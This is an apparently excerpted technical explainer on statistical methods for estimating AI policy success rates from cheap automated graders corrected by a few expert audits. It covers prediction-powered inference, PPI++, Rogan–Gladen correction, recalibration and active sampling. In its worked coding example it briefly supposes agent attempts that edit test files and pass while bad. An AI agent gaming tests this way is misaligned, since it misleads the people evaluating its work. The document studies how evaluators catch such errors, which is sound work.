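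Their most practical suggestion was to change the reviewers' task. $\gamma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.36 when crowdworkers corrected each summary, with the number of edits as its score, instead of rating it on a three-point scale. But edit counts measure something different from ratings, and collecting them cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15. At those prices the ratings were probably still better value, since the lower $\gamma$ cuts the number of judgments needed by only about a third.

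### What newer judges save

The savings have grown with better judges, though less than one might expect. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's. They used 33,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, and a smaller set from the benchmark MT-Bench. They calculated the saving as $\rho^2$, the share of human labels that the developer can drop without losing precision. When they repeatedly resampled the human labels to check this, the actual errors matched the predicted ones almost exactly.

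Off-the-shelf judges reduced the number of audits needed by between 5.7% and 12.2% on average. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters each saved 12.2%. Fine-tuning a similar reward model on existing human preferences tripled its saving there from 8.3% to 24.8%, even though the fine-tuning data left out the model under evaluation. With that saving, 200 audits give an estimate about as precise as 266 audits would without a judge. However, the judges were poor substitutes for people, because averaging a judge's verdicts without any correction left a large error no matter how many comparisons it graded.

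*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) found savings in the same range for machine translation. The study compared 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six datasets from the WMT translation competitions of 2022–2024. The goal was to determine which of two translation systems is better, and by how much. The best metric on each dataset would save about 9–19% of the human labels. GEMBA, a judge built on a large language model, would save 6–9% on the three datasets that included it.

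These savings are for comparing two systems, which is harder for a grader than scoring one. Squaring the correlations that Gao and colleagues report for single systems suggests that the best metrics would save roughly 16–32% when scoring one system. Scoring one is probably easier because a metric's scores partly reflect how hard each sentence is to translate, and that information cancels when both systems translate the same sentence. The 33% saving in the coding example is therefore at the optimistic end. But no judge in either study is newer than 2024, and current models are probably better at predicting expert verdicts. A developer has to measure how much better from their own audits, because the cap from expert disagreement also differs between tasks.

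To find out whether a new version of a policy beats the old one, a developer should still have experts audit both on the same tasks. Gao and colleagues found that using different tasks for each system raised the variance of a human-only comparison by between 16% and 181%, depending on the dataset. Adding a metric reduced this increase but didn't eliminate it.

### Prediction-powered inference

The current name for this approach comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They wanted to let scientists use machine-learning predictions, such as predicted protein structures, alongside a few real measurements. For an average, their estimate is the difference estimator, and they credit survey statisticians with it. They call the correction the *rectifier*. Their 95% confidence interval for an average is

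$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{F-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_F}{N}},$$

where the two $\hat\sigma^2$ terms are the estimated variances of the correction and of the cheap scores. In the coding example it runs from about 54% to 66%, while the audits alone give about 53% to 67%. With the worse grader it would run from 51% to 69%, so the plain method can widen the interval as well as narrow it.

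Angelopoulos and colleagues added a method that works with any black-box predictor and can estimate more than averages. Suppose an LLM judge scores outputs from 0 to 10 and the developer wants the median expert score. To test 6 as a candidate, the developer first finds the share of unaudited outputs that the judge scored 6 or less. If that share is 42%, and on the audited outputs the expert score is 6 or less eight percentage points more often than the judge's score is, the corrected share is 50%, so 6 is the estimated median. The confidence interval contains every candidate whose corrected share is statistically compatible with 50%. The same procedure works for regression coefficients and for other percentiles, which matter when a developer cares more about the worst outputs than the typical ones.

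The method doesn't require an accurate grader, but the grader must not be trained on the audits used to correct it. If the developer retrained it on the same 200 attempts, it would match the experts more closely on those attempts than on others, and the correction would be too small.

Sometimes the developer cares only about a fixed benchmark, and the audited attempts are a random subset of it. The audited attempts are then no longer a guess about anything, so the variance shrinks further. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, give it, at the best $\lambda$, as

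$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)(1-\rho^2)\,S_Y^2,$$

where $N$ is now the size of the whole benchmark, audited attempts included, and $S_Y^2$ is the variance of the gold labels. If experts audited 200 attempts out of 400, the standard error in the example would be about 2.0 points. But that number describes how the policy did on those 400 attempts. Using it as the margin of error for the policy's success rate on similar tasks would overstate the precision.

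### When there are too few audits to choose the weight

Nobody knows the best $\lambda$ in advance, so PPI++, which Angelopoulos and two colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates it by putting the sample covariance and variance into the formula for $\lambda^*$. In theory this can't do worse than the audits alone, because a useless grader gets a weight of zero. The PPI++ paper describes the resulting intervals as ones that "always improve on classical intervals".

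That is true only in the limit of many audits. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the exact variance for small numbers. The developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same scarce audits, and mistakes in $\lambda$ add noise. If the scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and cheap grades are unlimited, the ratio of the PPI++ variance to the variance of the audits alone is

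$$1 + \frac{1}{n-1} - \frac{n-2}{n-1}\,\rho^2.$$

The $1/(n-1)$ is the price of estimating $\lambda$, and the term with $\rho^2$ is the benefit. With a useless grader the developer pays the price and gets nothing back, which raises the variance by about 5% with 20 audits. PPI++ beats the audits alone only if

$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}},$$

which is 0.24 for 20 audits and 0.07 for 200. Simulation researchers had worked out the same penalty for control variates by 1981.

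Most graders worth using meet these thresholds, but the formula is only a rule of thumb for other kinds of data. Mani and colleagues tested it on protein data from the original PPI++ work, where the cheap labels came from the structure-prediction system AlphaFold and had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. The formula predicts that PPI++ should beat using the true labels alone once there are at least four of them, but in their experiments it needed about 10. With weaker cheap labels, PPI++ did worse than the true labels alone at first and needed more of them to catch up.

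A more serious problem is that the confidence intervals can be too narrow. Standard PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the estimated variance, then uses the same audits to report that variance. The reported interval is therefore always narrower than the one from the audits alone, even when the estimate is worse, so a narrower interval isn't evidence that the grader helped. With 20 labels on the protein data, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' simulated comparisons of two equally good systems, also with 20 labels, the standard test declared a winner in up to 12% of trials instead of the intended 5%. With human scores alone, the error rate never rose above 6%.

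Estimating $\lambda$ on the same audits also brings back a small bias. For the coding example, the formula in *No Free Lunch* gives a bias of about a tenth of a point with 200 audits and just over one point with 20, neither of which is large compared with the standard error.

The usual fix is *cross-fitting*. The developer splits the audits in half, estimates $\lambda$ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. This removes the bias, and on the protein data the intervals covered the true value about as often as ordinary ones. But each $\lambda$ depends on half as many audits, so the break-even correlation rises to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.35 for 20 audits and 0.10 for 200. Mani and colleagues give an exact variance for cross-fitting that doesn't require normally distributed scores. By that formula, cross-fitting makes 200 audits worth about 296 and 20 audits worth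 about 25 in the coding example with unlimited cheap grades. With the worse grader, 200 audits are worth 201, and 20 are worth only 18.

Another option is to fix $\lambda$ before looking at the new audits, using an older batch or a rough guess. Any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased as long as the correction comes from audits of the current policy, so an out-of-date value only makes the estimate less precise. Because the variance changes little near the best value, this is probably the safest choice for someone with 20 audits and a test suite whose quality they roughly know. For comparing two systems, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each task's score difference, recomputes the whole estimate including $\lambda$, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. In their simulations, the false alarm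 rate stayed close to 5% even with 20 labels.

### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

Emmenegger and colleagues proved that, with many audits, shifting or rescaling the automated scores to match the experts' gains nothing over PPI++. A shift, such as subtracting 10 points from every score, cancels in the bracket of the weighted estimator, and $\lambda$ already accounts for the scale. Only a nonlinear adjustment can raise the correlation with the experts' scores, for instance one that gives the step from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale more weight than the step from 2 to 3.

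A pass/fail score has only two values, so any adjustment to it amounts to a shift and a rescaling, and a nonlinear correction can't improve on a linear one. To get more out of the same 200 audits, the developer of the coding agent would need a cheap score that distinguishes more than two kinds of attempt, such as the share of tests passed or an LLM judge's grade for the code. The developer would also have to use the audits to check that this score follows the experts' verdicts more closely than pass/fail does.

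## Correcting pass/fail judges and recalibrating scores

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and evaluators now apply the same formula to pass/fail graders. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses separate error rates for good and bad outputs, whereas the difference estimator needs only the grader's average error.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

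A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. In the coding example, the tests passed 110 of the 120 attempts that the experts passed, so their sensitivity was 0.917. They failed 50 of the 80 attempts that the experts failed, so their specificity was 0.625.

Passes come from good attempts that the tests rightly pass and from bad attempts that slip through. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the tests' pass rate is therefore

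$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}),$$

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

For the 10,000 unaudited attempts this is $0.325/0.542 = 0.60$, the same answer as before.

The first equation also shows that a grader's bias depends on how good the policy is, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. This test suite overestimates the success rate by 10 points for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time. It would overestimate by less than a point at 80% and underestimate above about 82%, because few bad attempts remain for it to pass by mistake. Subtracting 10 points would badly underestimate the success rates of these stronger policies, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would still work.

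### Why dividing by a small number adds noise

Call the denominator $d = \text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Here it is 0.54, so an extra point of true success raises the pass rate by only 0.54 points. To undo this, the formula multiplies by $1/d$, or 1.85, and it magnifies every error in the inputs by the same factor. The variance is approximately

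$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{d^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{n_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{n_1}\right],$$

where $n_0 = 80$ and $n_1 = 120$ are the numbers of audited attempts that turned out bad and good. The standard error is 5.0 points. The audits alone gave 3.5, so using the tests this way is like throwing away about half of the 200 audits. With the worse grader from the previous section, $d$ is only 0.125 and the standard error is about 26 points.

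Nearly all of this noise comes from estimating the two error rates on a few audits. A developer who knew both rates exactly would get a standard error of about 0.85 points from the automated grades alone.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains the loss by showing that the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the weighted estimator from the previous section with $\lambda = 1/d$. In the example, that weight is 1.85, three times the best weight of 0.61. If the tests had passed 73% of the large batch, Rogan–Gladen would put the true rate at 65.5%, compared with 61.8% at the best weight. The Rogan–Gladen formula treats the large batch's three extra points as a real difference in quality between the unaudited and audited attempts. When both sets are random draws from one policy, much of that gap is chance variation in which attempts the tests misgraded.

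With unlimited cheap grades, the variance at $\lambda = 1/d$ simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2},$$

which is $1/\rho^2$ times the variance at the best weight. Rogan–Gladen therefore beats the audits alone only if $\rho^2$ exceeds one half, which means a correlation above 0.71 between grader and expert. The test suite's correlation is 0.58.

### Intervals, simulations and real judges

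*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rogan–Gladen for LLM judges and supplies a confidence interval. The method first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the cheap grades, then computes the interval using the variance above. The added counts stop a small sample from producing an error rate of exactly zero. In the coding example, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

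They tested it in simulations at 21 true success rates from 0% to 100%, using 1,000 automated grades, 200 audits and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at each rate. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few success rates.

Lee and colleagues also shorten the interval by choosing how many good and how many bad outputs to audit. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly

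$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}.$$

In the example this means 95 bad attempts and 105 good ones, which lowers the standard error only from 5.0 points to 4.8. This split is hard to arrange because nobody knows which outputs are good until an expert has looked at them. A developer who already has labelled outputs can choose from those, but must then assume that the grader's error rates are the same on old and new outputs.

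Correcting a judge's verdicts is better than using the same expert audits alone only if the judge is accurate enough. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case of a 50% success rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against this standard on Chatbot Arena comparisons, treating human votes as the truth. None met it, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. The strongest judges of late 2026 might also meet the standard on Chatbot Arena.

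The noise that correction adds can spoil a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by human votes, then checked how often the raw and corrected scores reproduced that ranking across 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never did, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores reproduced it in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. When the share of human labels rose from 10% to 40%, the corrected scores did better again, reproducing the ranking in 75% of splits compared with 61% for the raw scores.

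Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if the audits are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation and the judge is imperfect but better than chance, even the plain difference estimator has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen. They also proved that, for pass/fail labels, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

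Their test on real data used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a tenth of them as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for the difference estimator, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, the last of which covers most of the possible range. An ordinary interval from the same 41 to 49 human votes, without the judges, would be only about 0.25 wide. The judges were weak ($d$ between 0.14 and 0.46) and seem not to have improved on the human votes alone.

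### Corrected rates below zero

The formula can also return impossible answers. In the coding example, a pass rate below 37.5% gives a negative success rate, and one above 91.7% gives a success rate over 100%. This happens most easily when one of the error rates is estimated from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the results of a judge that checked whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

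*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations by a commercial transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. For this batch, the formula gives a corrected defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates, and no other rescaling could recover the missed defects.

A common response is to replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge's specificity was 0.968, so it would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, and the corrected rate became zero whenever the raw rate fell below 3.2%. Such a zero means that the rate is too low to distinguish from zero with this judge, so it should be reported with an interval. The study built its intervals by resampling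 the papers 10,000 times and redrawing both of the judge's error rates each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty from estimating those rates on 164 labelled pairs.

### Sharing one set of audits between models

Rogan–Gladen is noisy, but its main attraction is that its audits can be reused. If the grader's verdict depends only on whether an output is good, its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every policy. A developer could then measure them once, on a large audited set, and apply them to every later model without new audits. When Lee and colleagues simulated a success rate of 50% in the unaudited set and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the audited one, Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased but the difference estimator didn't.

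If the error rates do differ, the estimate for the new policy is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(\text{Se}_{\text{new}} - \text{Se}_{\text{old}}) + (1-\theta)(\text{Sp}_{\text{old}} - \text{Sp}_{\text{new}})}{d_{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose the tests' specificity is 0.575 on a new coding policy, five points lower than on the old one, and the new policy also succeeds 60% of the time. Correcting with the old policy's specificity gives an estimate 3.7 points too high. More audits of the old policy won't reduce this error, and the error is larger when the judge is weak, because $d$ is again in the denominator.

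Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them worse, as Fiedler showed with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as judge put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen, with error rates measured on Qwen's answers and applied to both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

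Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right with the same total labelling budget as the shared version, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting $d$ for each model, and the difference in $d$ between them, before trusting a comparison. On biology, these figures clearly showed that the comparison was unreliable. On mathematics, the difference in $d$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet shared calibration still produced a significant gap between two models that were practically tied. Checking $d$ also requires audits of every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing calibration.

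A judge's error rates can depend on the kind of output, so they can differ between agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges of web agents passed 84–88% of successful runs in the shortest third but only 18–48% in the longest third. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the Rogan–Gladen correction, using one pair of error rates for all agents, had a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Random audits of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points.

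One could instead estimate separate error rates for each kind of run. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 combinations of length, task family and tool use. Even with 4,800 labels, about a fifth of the target agents' runs fell in combinations with too few labels to use, and the typical error was 7.7 points. Randomly auditing 12% of the target runs reduced the typical error to about 2 points, which is a strong argument for auditing the current policy when a developer can.

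### Recalibrating graded scores

A judge that grades on a scale may give outputs marks they don't deserve. One could extend Rogan–Gladen to correct for this by estimating how often outputs that deserve each mark receive each of the others. With six marks, this requires 30 separate error rates. When Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers scored on a six-point reviewing scale, the judge put 312 in a category where 250 belonged. The corrected count was 265, but its standard error was about five times that of the uncorrected count.

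*Recalibration* is usually easier. The developer uses the audits to fit a map from the judge's mark to the expected gold score, then uses the mapped value as the cheap score in the difference estimator. Suppose an LLM judge has also marked each of the 200 audited coding attempts out of 10, using only four different marks.

| Judge's mark | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
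| **Expert passes** | 3 | 8 | 35 | 74 |
| **Gold rate** | 10% | 20% | 70% | 92.5% |

A *linear* map fits the best straight line through these points. It assigns a gold rate of 49% to a mark of 7, when the audits show 20%, and a slightly negative rate to a mark of 4. An *isotonic* map can take any shape as long as a higher mark never gets a lower value. Here it returns the bottom row. If the attempts marked 4 had done better than those marked 7, it would have given both groups their pooled rate. With the 10,000 cheap grades, and ignoring the noise in fitting the map, the linear version makes the 200 audits as informative as about 320 and the isotonic version about 375, compared with 298 for the pass/fail tests. *Regression* with a more flexible model can also use other features of the output, such as its length, but it needs more audits to fit well.

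The linear map, like any straight-line rescaling, gains nothing over PPI++ when there are many audits. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) proved that the isotonic version has the lowest variance in large samples of any map that preserves the judge's order. The gain may be small, however. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings and found that recalibration did not consistently make an estimate more precise if it already used the judges' scores.

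Fitting the map counts as training the grader, so the developer has to measure the remaining error on other audits. If the developer uses all 200 audits for both, the mapped scores average exactly 60% on those attempts and the correction is always zero, a problem that *Right Order, Wrong Scale* points out for isotonic maps. Cross-fitting avoids this, as it does when the developer estimates $\lambda$. The overlap matters less with many audits, and van der Laan and van der Laan prove that an isotonic map fitted and used on the same audits still gives valid intervals as the number of audits grows.

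Even when a judge's average error is zero, its errors can also differ between models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel scores to fit isotonic maps for a jury of LLM judges that was stricter than the experts. Recalibration reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 29% to 13%. But the maps pooled scores across models, so a model whose diagnoses the jury particularly overrated would stay overrated.

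### Methods for very few audits

With 20 audits, even a single weight is hard to estimate. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, observed that choosing $\lambda$ is the same problem as fitting a regression slope, so the standard remedy for noisy slopes applies. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty $\alpha$ to the denominator,

$$\lambda_\alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,F)}{\text{Var}(F)+\alpha},$$

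which pulls the weight towards zero and the estimate towards the audits alone. In the coding example, $\alpha = 0.1$ would lower the weight from 0.62 to 0.42, where the standard error is still close to its minimum. The advantage is that a lucky sample of 20 can't produce a wildly large weight. Eyre and Madras choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation on the audits. They also tried an S-shaped curve in place of the line, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. One of their tests estimated how often language models refuse requests, from a few human labels and 1,000 automated ones. When labels were scarce, the two regularised methods gave less noisy estimates than PPI++.

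*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the judge's error rates. Its method finds the combination of success rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the data, including the cheap grades, most likely, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within 75% credible intervals computed from the audits. In the coding example, sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 0.88 and 0.94 and specificity between roughly 0.56 and 0.68. With fewer audits, these intervals widen.

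This accepts a little bias in return for less variance. On toxic comments and unsafe model responses, it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as 10% more audits would give. A version that also sorted outputs by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. But if the bounds exclude the true error rates, collecting more data will not remove the bias, so tight bounds carried over from another model would bring back Fiedler's problem. The paper's theory covers error rates fixed at single values, and the intervals that the method uses are supported only by experiments.

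### What has to stay the same

When the audits are a random sample of the current policy's outputs, all the assumptions behind these methods hold, and the developer can choose on precision alone, which favours PPI++ or a recalibrated score. When the audits come from somewhere else, some of the assumptions can fail while others still hold.

Suppose the developer has the same 200 audits, but the tests now pass 81% of a new batch that nobody has audited. The methods give different answers, and the 81% pass rate fits all of them equally well. Only new audits can show which method's assumption held.

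| Method | What must be the same in audited and unaudited outputs | Estimate for the new batch |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw pass rate** | Nothing, but the grader's errors must cancel out | 81% |
| **Audits alone** | The true success rate | 60% |
| **Difference estimator** | The grader's mean error | 71% |
| **PPI++ at the best weight, recalibrated scores** | The gold rate given the grader's verdict or mark | 67% |
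| **Rogan–Gladen** | The grader's verdict given the truth (sensitivity and specificity) | 80% |
| **Constrained likelihood** | All of these except the cancelling errors | Depends on the bounds |

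## Choosing which outputs to audit and how many

Random audits keep an estimate unbiased, but experts spend most of their time on work the grader scored correctly. In the coding example, they agreed with the tests on 160 of the 200 attempts. A developer can send experts more of the attempts that look wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as every attempt has a known, non-zero chance of an audit and the developer divides each audited error by that chance.

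### Unequal chances and the weights that undo them

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 coding attempts look suspicious, perhaps because the agent edited a test file. All 1,000 passed the tests, but 700 are bad. The other 9,000 look ordinary but include 800 bad attempts that passed and 500 good ones that failed. The tests therefore overcount successes by $700 + 800 - 500 = 1{,}000$, the usual 10 percentage points.

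If the developer audits 200 attempts, all of them suspicious, about 140 turn out to be bad. The average correction is −0.70, and the difference estimator gives a success rate of 0% for a policy that actually succeeds 60% of the time. Applying the correction only to the suspicious group gives 63%. This is closer, but it assumes the tests make no net error on ordinary attempts, and auditing more suspicious attempts would never reveal the remaining three-point error.

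Now suppose each suspicious attempt has a 10% chance of an audit and each ordinary attempt has a 1% chance. The developer audits about 100 suspicious attempts, finding 70 bad passes, and about 90 ordinary ones, finding 8 bad passes and 5 good fails. Weighting all 190 audits equally gives a correction of −38 points and an estimate of 32%. Dividing each error by its attempt's chance of an audit instead counts each suspicious error 10 times and each ordinary error 100 times. The total is $-700 - 800 + 500 = -1{,}000$, so the correction is −10 points and the estimate is 60%.

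Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. In general the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - F_i)\right],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the chance of auditing attempt $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the developer audits it and 0 if not. The ratio $\xi_i/\pi_i$ averages exactly one, so on average each error counts once. Chew and Williams used the same device for rechecking audits. The chances have to come from a random draw with recorded probabilities, because an expert's hunch that something looks odd has no known probability to divide by.

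Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, studied leaderboards that choose which pairs of models people compare. If the analyst ignores that some pairs are more likely to be chosen than others, the pairs compared most often get too much influence, and the ranking can be wrong no matter how many votes are collected. They also proved that, unless the automated judge is perfect, some random sampling must continue for the estimates to stay valid.

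Weighting removes the bias, but it can add noise. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-F)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right),$$

so an error on an attempt that had a tiny chance of an audit is expensive. The 190 weighted audits have a standard error of 3.7 points, while 190 random ones would have 3.3. The developer favoured the suspicious attempts too strongly, since 1,300 of the 2,000 grading errors were among the ordinary ones.

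### How many audits to buy

The number of audits depends on the precision the developer needs. With unlimited automated grades, random audits and the best weight $\lambda$, the coding example needs about 245 audits for a 95% margin of error of 5 points, and about 980 for a margin of 2.5 points.

If cheap grades also cost money, the developer has to decide how many outputs to grade for each one audited. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the share to audit that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

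$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(Y)-\text{MSE}}}.$$

Here $c_g$ is the cost of a cheap grade, $c_h$ the cost of an audit, and MSE the mean squared gap between the cheap score and the gold label. For pass/fail verdicts, the MSE is simply the share of outputs on which grader and expert disagree, which is 0.20 in the example. The variance of the gold labels is 0.24. If a grade costs $0.10 and an audit $100, then

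$$p^* = \sqrt{0.001 \times \frac{0.20}{0.04}} \approx 0.07.$$

The developer should audit about 7% of the graded outputs. A budget of $20,000 would pay for roughly 2,800 grades and 197 audits, and give an estimate as precise as $23,300 of audits alone. Any rate between 2% and 20% saves 12–14% of the cost of using audits alone, so the exact rate hardly matters. The best rate is proportional to the square root of the cost of a grade divided by the cost of an audit, so making audits ten times cheaper would raise it to only 22%.

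The formula gives a rate of 100% when the MSE reaches $\frac{c_h}{c_h+c_g}\text{Var}(Y)$, which at these prices is almost exactly the variance of the gold labels. At that point, correcting the cheap grade takes at least as much expert work as ignoring it. Like the worse grader considered earlier, a test suite that disagreed with the experts on 40% of attempts would be well past this limit.

But the MSE includes the grader's bias, which a developer can easily remove. In the example, experts pass 79% of the outputs the grader passes and 17% of those it fails, so replacing the grader's pass with 0.79 and its fail with 0.17 lowers the MSE to 0.16. Ignoring the noise in fitting these values, the best rate falls to about 4.5% and the saving rises from 14% to about 31%. Recalibrating the worse grader the same way brings it just inside the limit, at a rate of 23%, though it saves only 1% of the budget.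 It makes sense to recalibrate a grader before concluding that it is useless.

Nobody knows the MSE and the variance in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues got better results by using estimates from comparisons of other models than by auditing all of the first 200 outputs. A version of the method that also chose which outputs to audit estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, with a typical error of five percentage points, on about 40% of the budget required for expensive ratings alone. But the expensive rater was a panel of ten Gemini votes, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate such panels. Human experts would probably be harder to predict.

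*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) used expert labels to measure a judge's error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction. This could beat ordinary random audits for only 6 of 56 model–judge pairings on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and only if an expert label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six. On a benchmark with images, no pairing could save labels at any price. PPI++, which is less noisy, would probably have done better.

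The grader already scores every output during training, so the developer can use all of its scores at no extra cost and buy as many audits as the budget allows.

### Auditing where the grader is likely to be wrong

The variance formula also shows which outputs are most worth auditing. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proved that the best chance is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error on that kind of output,

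$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(Y-F)^2 \mid x]}.$$

This is called *active sampling*. For a pass/fail grader, the quantity under the root is the probability that the verdict is wrong. In the example, that probability is 70% for suspicious attempts and 14% for ordinary ones, so suspicious attempts should get audits about 2.2 times as often. With 200 audits, 39 go to suspicious attempts and 161 to ordinary ones. The standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 3.2 for random audits, so 200 audits chosen this way are about as precise as 221 random ones.

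If the developer audited in proportion to the probability of an error instead of its square root, 70 audits would go to suspicious attempts, and the standard error would be exactly the same as with random audits. The audits would find errors more often among the suspicious attempts, but the rare errors found elsewhere would carry correspondingly larger weights.

In practice the developer has to estimate the error. When a grader gives a probability $p$ that the output is good, Zrnic and Candès use $2\min(p, 1-p)$ as the uncertainty score. For numerical scores, they train a second model to predict the size of the error. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses a more flexible method, fitting the audit probability as a smooth function of the uncertainty score.

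An estimated audit chance needs a minimum. Suppose the score gives an attempt a one-in-a-thousand chance of an audit, but it is drawn and the tests turn out to be wrong. That one error counts 1,000 times and moves the estimate for 10,000 attempts by 10 points. Zrnic and Candès mix the active rule with random sampling, by default half and half. With 200 audits, every attempt then has at least a 1% chance of an audit, and no single error can move the estimate by more than one point. The mixture also corrects for leaving out the square root. When random sampling is mixed into the rule that gained nothing, 45 audits go to suspicious attempts and the standard error is practically the best possible.

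An output's chance of being audited can't exceed 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the best rule under this limit audits every output whose expected error is above some threshold, and audits the others with probability proportional to their expected error. The limit rarely matters when audits are expensive, because at an average audit rate of 2%, an output would need 50 times the average chance to reach it.

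### Gains and failures of active sampling

Zrnic and Candès compared active and random sampling, using the same predictions for both. Active sampling needed about 25% fewer labels to estimate approval of two politicians from a survey, 20–25% fewer in a study of protein structures, and over 60% fewer in a regression of income on age. None of these tasks involved grading AI outputs.

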